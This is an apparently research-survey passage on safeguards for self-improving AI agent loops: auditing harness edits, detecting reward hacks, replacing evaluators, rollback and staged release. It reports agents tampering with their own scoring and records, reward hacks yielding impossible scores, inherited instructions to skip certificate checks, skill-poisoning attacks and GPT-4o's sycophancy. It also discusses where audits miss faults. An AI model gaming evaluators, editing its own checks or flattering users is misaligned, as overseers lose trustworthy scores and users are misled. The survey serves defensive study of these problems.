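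Hiding the scores therefore had no downside for these agents, and it protects against the less common search that exploits the scores. The protection is incomplete because, as Sun and colleagues proved, accept-or-reject decisions also leak information.

Bertran and colleagues also describe an audit that checks whether a result can be reproduced from a short description. One agent summarizes a promising model's method in at most 128 tokens. A fresh agent receives the summary and the training data, but not the validation data or the original code, and tries to rebuild the model. If the original did well by memorizing validation examples, that information will not fit in the summary, so the rebuilt model should do worse.

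To test this, the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score above all else. Of 102 saved models, 38 performed more than 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data. The audit flagged all 38, along with six of the other 64. This overfitting was unusually blatant, and subtler cases may be harder to detect. The audit would also miss a reward hack that is easy to describe. For example, a fresh agent could easily rebuild the cache policy that kept every entry, and the faulty evaluator would give it the same high score.

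### Inspecting the changes

Re-scoring tests a candidate without inspecting what is inside it. When a loop can edit its own harness, a designer may also want to know whether an edit affected how the loop measures, selects or records its versions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tested how well language models can find such edits.

The researchers needed cases with known answers, so they planted faults in real harness changes recorded from three published systems. The model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a rule, such as that a stored score must match the measured one. The auditor received the whole change and the original files, and had to identify the faulty lines. The harmless edits let the researchers measure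 false alarms and made it harder for an auditor to succeed by recognizing GPT's coding style.

The last column of the table shows how often a flag would be right if 5% of edits were bad and the auditors' error rates stayed the same outside the test.

| Auditor | Bad edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 | 87% |
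| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 | 32% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 | 5% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are bad. Luna flags about 37 of them, but it also flags 60 of the 950 harmless ones. Only about 37 of its 97 flags (38%) are therefore right, although it is a fairly accurate auditor. If only 1% of edits were bad, about 11% of its flags would be right.

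This affects what the loop should do with a flag. Rejecting every flagged edit would discard 60 harmless edits to stop 37 bad ones, which may be acceptable if the proposer can easily suggest others. If a person checks each flag instead, they must review 97 edits to confirm 37 faults. An auditor like Gemini 3.7 Flash suits automatic rejection because it rarely raises a false alarm, but it would miss three quarters of the faults. Asking a second model to check the flags would help less than if the two models' errors were independent, because model judges tend to make the same mistakes.

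### How common is harness tampering?

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for its low cost and used it to audit the published records of five systems. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents evolve agents over many rounds, and HyperAgents can also rewrite the part that proposes changes. ScientistOne automates research and edits its task workspace, but doesn't evolve its own harness.

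| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final agent's lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The affected parts varied between systems, so an auditor that watches only the scoring code would miss many of the findings. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned the records of versions and results. In ADAS, the largest group, at 42%, concerned how the harness ran its agents. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations.

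These rates probably overstate the problem, but it is hard to know by how much. Luna's 6.3% false-alarm rate applies to each harmless edit, and an iteration can contain many edits. If it contained ten and the errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag at least one edit in 48% of clean iterations. With twenty edits, the figure would be 73%, about the same as the 73.6% rate for HyperAgents. If each affected iteration also contained one bad edit, the true rate for HyperAgents would be about 66% with ten harmless edits per iteration, but only 4% with twenty.

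The planted harmless edits were designed to look suspicious, so Luna may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. The researchers also inspected a sample of its findings by hand. But without a false-alarm rate for whole iterations, the percentages are better read as how often Luna flagged tampering rather than how often it occurred. This also applies to the findings in the final agents, since false alarms accumulate along a lineage too.

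The study deliberately applies the label "tampering" regardless of whether the agent intended to mislead or whether the edit helped its score. A careless edit that attributes a result to the wrong version counts the same as one that replaces a poor score with a perfect one. Designers have reason to look for both, because either can corrupt later decisions. But the tampering rates don't measure how often agents cheat or how much of the systems' reported improvement is false.

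### Vesper's review of scored programs

Few systems inspect candidates as part of the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a loop similar to AlphaEvolve in which a separate agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, that program cannot become a parent of later ones.

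The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. When a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of them in one setting and 7.8% in another. It flagged none from a cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks. That is plausible, but the study compares only two models, with two runs per setting, and does not measure the reviewer's error rate.

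The review also did not lead to better packings. Without it, the stronger model's runs produced scores above ten billion, although a valid packing cannot score more than about 2.88 because the circles must fit inside the square. When the researchers excluded scores above 3, the best score was 2.63599, while the two settings with a review reached 2.63599 and 2.63110. With the cheaper model, the review used part of the budget and found nothing, and the best scores were slightly lower than without it.

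A simple limit worked here because the hacks produced absurd scores. It would not catch a hack that scored 2.7, and most tasks have no known maximum. For packing problems, though, a program that independently checks the circles' final positions would use less compute and be more reliable than an agent that reads the code.

### How often to audit

SEAL audits every candidate before adoption. When that would take too many resources, a loop can audit a sample of rounds instead. If it audits a random tenth of rounds, and each audit has a 75% chance of finding a persistent fault in the harness, the chance of finding the fault in any given round is 7.5%. Such a fault goes undetected for about 13 rounds on average, and about one in twenty goes undetected for more than 38.

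This calculation assumes that each audit covers the whole harness, or everything that has changed since the last clean audit. If audits cover only the latest edit, there is only one chance to catch each fault, and 92.5% of faults will never be caught. The calculation also assumes that an audit's chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on whether earlier audits missed it. But an auditor that overlooks a certain kind of fault once may overlook it every time. In the worst case, the loop finds three quarters of faults after ten rounds on average and never finds the rest. In that case, varying the auditor or the method helps more than auditing more often.

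A fixed schedule with an audit every tenth round would find the same fault somewhat sooner, after about nine rounds on average. Random timing is worth the delay if candidates could come to behave differently when an audit is due.

A rough formula can guide the choice of frequency. Let λ be the chance that a new fault appears in a round, L the harm it does per round until someone finds it, d the chance that an audit finds it, and C the cost of an audit, including the time spent on false alarms. If the loop audits a fraction f of rounds, the average cost per round is about

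fC + λL / (fd)

which is lowest when

f = √(λL / (Cd)).

If a fault appears once every 100 rounds and does as much harm per round as an audit costs, then with d = 0.75 the best audit frequency is about one round in nine. If the fault does four times as much harm, audits should be twice as frequent. If the formula gives a value above 1, the loop should audit every round.

A designer will rarely know λ or L well, but the square root makes the answer fairly forgiving. An estimate of λ that is four times too high only doubles the number of audits. The formula doesn't suit changes whose harm continues after detection, such as an irreversible action in the outside world. Those need an audit before adoption. So do edits to the code that scores, selects or records versions, because a fault there can distort every later decision. (Removing a fault from the versions that inherited it is a separate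 problem, which belongs with rollback.)

### Refreshing the audit data

A re-scoring audit becomes less reliable as the loop learns from its decisions. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments with one-bit feedback and a planned 50 queries, an audit set of 5,000 examples guaranteed the first accepted model's accuracy to within 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh accepted improvement, the margin had grown to 4.7 points. Actual errors were smaller, but once the margin exceeds the gains that still matter, the audit can no longer guarantee that those gains are real. A designer can then replace the set and use the old examples as development data.

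New audit data is easy to produce when a simulator can generate it. Particle physicists have long tested their analyses on simulated data before applying them to real measurements. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) uses the same idea to test agents. An agent has up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program. The evaluator then freezes the program and runs it offline on many simulated datasets, each with a different hidden value of the quantity the program must measure. A program that has merely learned one answer will fail on the others. However, a simulator can leave out or misrepresent real effects, and every new dataset it generates will have the same flaws.

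Audits that rely on a limited supply of data also need rules fixed in advance. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes that researchers register the baseline, the validity rules and the statistical analysis before the run, and freeze the chosen candidate before anyone sees its final score. As with SGM's confirmation tests, every audit that starts uses up part of an error budget, even if it crashes.

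### Testing the auditor

Designers can test auditors as Wang and colleagues did, by planting known faults alongside similar harmless edits. The test should run on a disposable copy so that no planted fault reaches the working system. If the true detection rate is 75%, the standard error of the measured rate is 4.3 percentage points with 100 planted faults and 6.8 with 40. Designers should also count false alarms per round, because these determine how many investigations the loop will trigger.

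Planted faults also let an auditor estimate how many real ones remain. If an auditor finds 75% of the planted faults and 30 confirmed real ones, there were probably about 40 real faults, ten of them still undetected. This estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones, which is likely when the search has already eliminated the obvious ones.

The same approach works for faults in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) presents three machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that raise the score on a public test set but fail on a hidden one. Seven agents worked on the tasks with a public evaluator that they could read but not change. Two model judges classified 57.1% of the submissions, on average, as reward hacking. On the two tasks that asked for a numerical prediction, the typical increase in error on the hidden set was 1.005 for flagged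 submissions and 0.012 for the others. Misleading scores therefore occurred even though the agents could not edit the evaluator, and re-scoring on data without the shortcut exposed them.

The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of submissions, and a third judge from a different model family gave similar results. This agreement is less reassuring because the judges could see the scores on the hidden set. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the match between verdicts and hidden scores is a check on consistency, not independent evidence. A designer would have to withhold those scores to find out whether a judge can recognize a shortcut from the code alone.

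Test conditions should also resemble the loop in which the auditor will work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of them free of hacks. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it compared several, on a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Detection also improved when a group contained more clean records. These models date from January 2026, and newer ones may do better. An auditor's results on a test set where half the cases are bad may not carry over to a loop where one in twenty is. Showing the auditor several candidates from the same round is a simple way to give it a comparison.

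## Can the evaluator be changed while the system runs?

If a loop keeps the same evaluator for long enough, the scores tend to stop being useful. Either the proposer finds ways to exploit the evaluator, or nearly every candidate passes and the scores no longer separate good candidates from better ones. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) saw the second problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* when they evolved an agent to write scientific papers and used a fixed language model to review them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set.

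Replacing the evaluator makes old and new scores incomparable. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 60% of the incumbent's papers and a stricter new one accepts 40% of a candidate's. The candidate looks worse, but the new reviewer might have accepted only 30% of the incumbent's papers. Changes in human reviewers can cause the same problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose scores hid an improvement because the mix of reviewers had changed.

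An evaluator that changes along with the system can also drift away from the intended goal with it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. The loop's own scores would not reveal these blind spots.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator only at set times, and only if the new one does better on examples with known answers. (The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.)

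The search keeps an archive of workspaces. In the paper-writing experiment, each workspace contains a writer, a reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits all the code, including its own. Only the harness that runs and scores them stays fixed.

The harness divides the run into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer scores every writer, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the meta-agents' edits produce new reviewers, which the harness tests on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. For reviewers, the anchor is 100 papers, half accepted and half rejected by humans. The meta-agents can see results from a separate training set, but never from the anchor.

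At the end of an epoch, the harness replaces the current reviewer only if a challenger has a strictly higher anchor score. This score is a cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy, taken as the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for that accuracy. A challenger that is right on five papers out of five scores about 61%, so it would not replace a current reviewer that is right on 80 out of 100 and scores about 73%.

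After an evaluator is replaced, the harness deletes every record that depended on it and recalculates the rankings. In a coding experiment, for example, the harness keeps a coder's test results but deletes the old code reviewer's verdicts on the coder's patches. It also keeps the papers and programs in the archive, and the new evaluator scores them if the search returns to them.

In a control run that kept the old scores, a new reviewer had little influence on the ranking, which had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking before the replacement. Replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated.

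After a deletion, the new evaluator has to repeat some work. To limit this, the harness allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of 12,288 evaluations, it repeats at most about 24,600, even if it rescores everything at each replacement. If it could replace the evaluator after every evaluation, it could repeat up to about 75 million.

### How much worse can a replacement be?

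Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the whole anchor. If the harness's estimate for every candidate is within η of the exact score, and the harness picks the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

Suppose η is 2 points and the old evaluator's exact score is 80. The harness might estimate that score at 78 and a challenger's exact score of 76.1 at 78.1, and so choose the challenger. The new evaluator would then be 3.9 points worse than the old one, and the loss can never exceed 4 points.

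This limit applies to one replacement. If the harness estimates the scores again at each replacement, five replacements could lose up to 20 points. As with bio-creep, a designer can catch such a decline by also comparing the newest evaluator with the first.

If the harness tests every candidate on the whole anchor and compares exact scores, η is zero and the anchor score can't fall, but accuracy on other papers still can. With 100 papers in the anchor, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The anchor would need about 1,500 papers to have a 95% chance of measuring one reviewer's accuracy on similar papers to within 2 points.

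### Penalizing what the old evaluator accepted

An anchor of human-written papers can't show whether a reviewer is too lenient towards papers written by AI. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator baseline accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, which may reflect the self-preference described earlier.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore keeps an adversarial pool of the AI-written papers that replaced reviewers had accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score then comes from accepting good papers in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting papers in the pool.

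Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of the good papers and rejects 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the pool, for a score of 67.5. Another accepts 65% of the good papers and rejects 95% of the bad ones and 80% of the pool. It wins with a score of 76.25, although its accuracy on the anchor is five points lower. A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 50.

With the pool, the search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on held-out human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for a reviewer selected before the pool was used. The published rates imply that it accepted about 31 of the 50 papers that human reviewers had accepted, while the earlier reviewer accepted 38.

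Equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, and no human expert judged the AI-written papers. The method also assumes that the old reviewer was wrong to accept the papers in the pool. Because the pool changes after each replacement, the same reviewer's combined score can shift by up to 25 points. The 2η bound therefore no longer limits how far that score can fall between epochs.

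### Results

The table compares the Red Queen Gödel Machine with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. DeepSWE and Polyglot are programming benchmarks, and the proofs are for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Task | Scored by | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Tests, 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Tests, 166 tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
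| Reviewing papers | Human decisions, 100 papers | 88% | 84% (80% with the pool) |
| Grading proofs | Human grades, 100 proofs | Less accurate | More accurate, at a third of the search cost |
| Writing papers | Four model reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
| Writing proofs | Three model graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

On DeepSWE, the baseline and Red Queen searches both used the benchmark's tests, and the Red Queen search added an evolving code reviewer. Its best coder solved 23 held-out tasks, compared with 21 for the baseline's best. With one search per method and so few tasks, a gap of two could easily be chance. On Polyglot, the gap was three tasks out of 166, though the Red Queen search used fewer tokens.

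It is also doubtful that better code review produced the DeepSWE gain. The search replaced the reviewer three times before it generated the winning coder. All but the last reviewer accepted nearly all patches, including 82% to 100% of those that failed the tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The adversarial pool may partly explain this, because about 88% of the patches that earlier reviewers had accepted were correct.

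The paper-writing result is much larger, but it is based entirely on other models' reviews. Each writer produced 100 papers, and the four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of those from the best Red Queen writer. One of the four was the Red Queen search's own reviewer. Without it, the average acceptance rate is 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer and 25.7% for the baseline, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. The best writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with nearly the same number as the baseline. The writers therefore got better at producing papers that a varied panel of models accepts, which may or may not mean better science.

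Human labels give more direct but mixed evidence about the evaluators. The evolved proof grader was more accurate than the baseline's and took fewer resources to find, but the evolved paper reviewer was less accurate. In a separate test on 548 human-graded proofs, the full method agreed exactly with the human grade 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% when the search kept its evaluator fixed. Both figures are uncertain by about ten points. For proof writing, the advantage over a hand-built prover (4.33 against 4.07) disappears when the search's own grader is removed from the panel.

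### Does the evaluator need an anchor?

These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, whose unprotected game-playing agents passed their own tests while often playing worse than random. In both cases the evaluator changed with the system, but Guo's agents could adopt any tests, whereas a Red Queen reviewer must do better on labels that the loop can't edit. If a reviewer became lenient to suit its writer, it would start accepting bad papers in the anchor and lose to a stricter challenger.

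Some systems have improved without such labels. The system in *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between rewriting the prompt of a solver, which does the tasks, and the prompt of a grader, which scores them. It normally uses labelled examples only to choose which versions to keep and when to stop. In a 50-round run without labels, on professional tasks involving spreadsheets, the solver's win rate against human work rose from 47.6% to 53.1%, and the grader's agreement with the benchmark's own evaluator rose from 68.4% to 74.0%. With labels, the figures were 52.2% and 78.5%.

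Changing only one prompt at a time makes it easier to tell which change affected the scores. On a finance benchmark, the grader reached 75.0% agreement when DUET alternated between the two prompts and 70.1% when it changed both every round. Without the limit on the size of each edit, agreement was 67.2%, no better than at the start.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Red Queen Gödel Machine without its labelled anchor on 600 office-automation tasks. This version solved 33.7% of them, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt by the underlying model. The paper's own method also lacks labels, but its evaluator uses tools to inspect the files and records that the agent has changed, and a fixed reviewer compares old and new evaluators on the same outputs. This method solved 37.0% of the tasks, while a search that could see the benchmark's scores solved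 42.6%. The unanchored Red Queen version accepted 29% of the changes that made the agent worse, compared with 11% for the paper's method.

Systems can therefore sometimes improve without an anchor. Both systems could check work against a fixed written request, whereas Guo's agents had to work out how to play the game. But Lin and colleagues ran only three rounds per task, and even 50 rounds is short for an improvement loop. Without outside labels, nobody would know when the evaluator had begun to drift. The teams could report progress only because they had benchmark scores to compare against afterwards.

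### When the anchor is small, old or unlike the new outputs

When the anchor is small, a challenger can easily win by luck, especially if many compete. The cautious score penalizes challengers with few results but does not correct for the number of challengers. Each replacement also reveals a little about the anchor's labels, as accept-or-reject decisions do in an audit, so a designer should test the winning evaluator on fresh labelled examples.

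An anchor can also become too easy or test the wrong things as the system improves. On DeepSWE, the code reviewer's anchor consisted of patches by three other models, while the search produced patches with GPT-6 Astra. When one reviewer replaced another, the anchor score rose from 0.22 to 0.36, but the share of failing patches accepted rose from 82% to 92%. These shares come from only 33 and 25 failing patches, so the increase could be chance, but they show no sign of the improvement seen on the anchor.

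In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of new outputs more directly. Their system writes a program to check whether an agent has organized files as instructed, freezes it during each search, and revises it between searches. The checking programs agreed with the benchmark's own verifier on all 141 system-generated test cases, but on only 113 of 122 new agent results. Three of the nine errors were false acceptances, which the team found only by consulting the benchmark's verifier. They then added test cases based on these errors and required each revised program to keep all its earlier verdicts, and the revisions fixed all three false acceptances.

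A designer can check for the same problem by having experts label a random sample of recent outputs. If an evaluator is 85% accurate on the old anchor but 60% accurate on 50 recent outputs, the gap is too large to be sampling error alone, and the anchor needs newer examples. Adding these examples changes the measure again, so *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping the earlier references and rescoring saved versions of the system with each version of the evaluator.

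The old anchor remains useful for detecting accidental changes. An evaluator that runs on a company's hosted model may change without notice when the company updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing human-labelled items into the evaluator's work at regular intervals. Since the items and labels never change, a lasting shift in the evaluator's scores on them means that the evaluator has changed. If those scores stay the same while the system's scores fall, the system or its tasks have probably changed.

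Even with a good anchor, choosing evaluators only by their anchor scores won't improve them on anything the labels don't measure. In a blog post about their work, Iacob and colleagues suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, as they did with the adversarial pool. For example, a designer could require each new evaluator to stay within two points of the first one's anchor score, then choose the qualifying evaluator that is most accurate on recent, expert-labelled outputs.

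## What must a rollback restore, and when does it fail?

An improvement loop can deal with a bad change in several ways. It can reject the candidate before adopting it, which wastes one proposal but leaves nothing to clean up. It can revert to the version before the bad change, which also discards every good change adopted since. Or it can remove only the bad change and everything derived from it, which preserves more good changes but requires a record of what each change was derived from.

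Suppose that in round 40 a loop adopts a harness edit that hides error messages from the agent, and an audit exposes it in round 60. By then the loop has adopted twelve more changes, five of which depend on the edit. Reverting to round 39 loses all twelve. Removing only the edit and the five changes that depend on it keeps the other seven, but those seven have never run together without the edit, so the loop has to test the combination before using it.

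*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) formally defines such a removal for an agent's beliefs. The descendants of a faulty premise are all the beliefs that have it among their direct or indirect justifications. The rollback removes the premise and its descendants and leaves every other belief in place. A repair step can then restore corrected versions of some removed beliefs. The same definition works for edits to a program, provided the loop has recorded which edits depend on which.

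### What to save

A loop that saves only its code can't return to an earlier state, because much of what shapes its behaviour lies elsewhere.

| State | What can go wrong if a rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Code and prompts | The old program runs under new instructions, or fails to run |
| Model weights | The trained behaviour stays |
| Optimiser state (running averages from recent training steps) | Training continues in the direction of the bad steps |
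| Tests and other evaluators | A loosened test keeps passing bad candidates |
| Memory | Notes from the bad version influence the restored one |
| Learned skills | The agent keeps using a faulty routine |
| Archive | The search picks the bad version or its descendants as parents |
| Scores | An inflated score blocks better candidates |

A rollback needs to restore all of these from the same moment, because no evaluator has scored, for example, round 39's code running with round 60's memory.

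The saved state should also include the error budget, but a rollback should not reset it. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the first confirmation test gets 2.5 percentage points of a 5% error budget. A loop that reset the budget at each of ten rollbacks would run ten tests at 2.5%, and the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 22%. The count of audit queries should also carry over after a rollback, because restoring old code doesn't make used audit data fresh again. Keeping a description of the failed change also helps the proposer avoid suggesting it again.

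### Changes that outlive their source

Correcting the original mistake often leaves its consequences in place. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with HyperAgents, a system that can rewrite its own proposer. The researchers added benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning, and the system gave its agent a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared in a run on a benchmark that explicitly penalized the vulnerability. Pu and colleagues also cite SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns poisoned experience into separately stored skills that can survive the deletion of the original record.

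The same thing happens within a single task. In experiments in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record had no effect on leakage because its content survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A method that tracked where each item came from and reran only the affected steps removed the leak completely. It matched a full reset while recomputing 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

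Removing everything derived can be expensive, however. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a memory system that encrypts each derived memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so that destroying a source's key makes all its descendants unreadable. If a memory draws on f conversation turns and the user deletes a random share p of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about

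(1 − p)^f.

Typical summaries in the experiments drew on more than a hundred turns, so deleting 1% of the turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. An improvement loop has the same problem if it records only that each version descends from the one before. Every version after a bad change then counts as its descendant, so removing the change and its descendants is no better than reverting to the version before it. To avoid this, the loop has to record dependencies between individual edits, skills and notes.

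*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to recover some of what is lost when a wrong source is removed. The system first withdraws everything derived from that source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. It tests each rebuilt item and returns it to use only if the item and everything it depends on pass. To choose what to rebuild, the system gives each item a value w and a repair cost c, and looks for the set with the largest total net value, w − λc, where λ sets the weight given to c. The set must include the prerequisites of every item in it. If a skill has a net value of 3 and needs a summary with a net value of −1, rebuilding both adds 2 to the total.

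Experiments compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on records of agents using tools and long-term memory. After a source changed, the existing systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available, and more than 92% of later actions still used outdated information. MemoRepair reduced both figures to zero. This follows from its design, but only if the record of dependencies is complete, which the experiments assumed. MemoRepair rebuilt 5% to 45% of the items it could attempt, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. That was over 90% of what exhaustive repair achieved, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

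Complete records of this kind seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that 153 of 435 works address where stored information came from, but most of them only log the origin and do not maintain it in a form a rollback could use. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when the agent resumes adapting afterwards. They point out that one successful example is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a recovery has to deal with every place where the bad influence could resurface.

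### Replaying and branching the record

One way to keep such records is to store every event in a log and compute the current state from it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores an agent's rules, tool calls and outputs as events in a log that the agent can add to but not rewrite. Each event records what produced it and which earlier event, if any, triggered it. Replaying the log from the beginning to any point rebuilds the agent's state at that point.

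Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so ActiveGraph also stores every response, filed under a fingerprint of the exact request. A replay uses the stored responses instead of calling the model again. In a strict replay, the system reruns each step and reports the first event that differs from the log. An engineer can also branch the log by copying it up to a chosen event, changing something and continuing from there. Branching a 200-step run at step 150 requires new computation only from step 150 onwards.

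After a loop finds a bad change, an engineer could branch the run just before the loop adopted the change, run forward without it and compare the two histories. Most of the later model calls would need new responses, though, because requests that depended on the change would no longer match their stored fingerprints.

Nakajima discusses rollback for self-improving agents but did not build or test such an agent. The demonstration is a research task on three companies, with 671 events and 103 model calls. Replay takes longer as the log grows, and ActiveGraph does not yet save intermediate checkpoints, which a loop running for weeks would need.

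### How far back to keep versions

A loop can revert only to a version it still has, so the history must be longer than the time it takes to find a fault. In the earlier audit example, each round has a 7.5% chance of exposing a persistent fault. The chance of finding it within k rounds is

1 − 0.925^k.

This probability reaches 50% after 9 rounds, 90% after 30, 95% after 39 and 99% after 60. For a single fault, a loop that keeps 39 rounds of history will therefore still have a clean version in at least 95% of cases. If ten faults appear during a run, the loop needs 68 rounds of history to have a 95% chance of being able to revert every one.

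If the auditor always overlooks a kind of fault, no amount of history is enough to recover from it. Some edits flagged in HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine had persisted for at least 70 rounds, and a rollback with 39 rounds of history could not go back far enough to remove a genuine fault of that age.

Keeping a few much older versions as a precaution takes little storage. Eleven versions, about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 rounds old, cover the whole period, and the loop never has to go back more than about twice as far as necessary. This spacing saves the most storage for model weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and roughly 98 gigabytes with a common form of optimiser state, so 39 full copies would take almost 4 terabytes. Code and prompts take so little space that a loop can usually keep every version.

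### Staged release and automatic triggers

A staged release limits how many users a bad version can affect. The operator gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their results with everyone else's, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend that whenever operators deploy a changed model, they run safety checks on such a trial group (often called a canary) and keep the ability to restore the previous version.

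The trial group must be large enough to show the harm. Suppose users normally rate 2% of answers as bad, and the operator wants to notice a rise to 2.5%. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand and a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the trial needs about 16,000 rated answers. Detecting a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000 would take far more, and a harm that users don't notice would never appear in the ratings.

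An automatic trigger can restore the old version as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. But frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a trigger checks one measurement every hour for three days, and each check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly reverse about 7% of harmless releases. With ten independent measurements, the figure is 51%. A betting test like the one in PACE limits the total chance of a false alarm for each measurement, no matter how many times it is checked.

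Whether false alarms matter depends on how much harm an unnecessary reversal does compared with leaving a bad release in place. Suppose 5% of releases are harmful and the trigger catches 80% of those. With a 7% false-alarm rate, about 38% of reversals are justified, and the trigger is worth using if leaving a bad release in place is at least 1.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary reversal. If the false-alarm rate is 51%, only about 8% are justified, and leaving a bad release in place has to be at least 12 times as harmful. An unnecessary reversal may discard a better version, and operators who see too many may switch the trigger off.

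### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial group gives little protection if the measurements miss the problem. OpenAI found this out when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update. People decided on the release, so this wasn't an automated loop, but *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describe the company's evaluation signals and the reversal in unusual detail.

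The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

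Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The testers did not identify sycophancy as a problem, and the release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

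The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal itself went fairly smoothly because the old model was still available and the company noticed the problem within days.

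The evaluation before the release was weaker than it looked because user ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measurements in the trial. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. An automatic rollback trigger based on the same ratings would probably not have fired.

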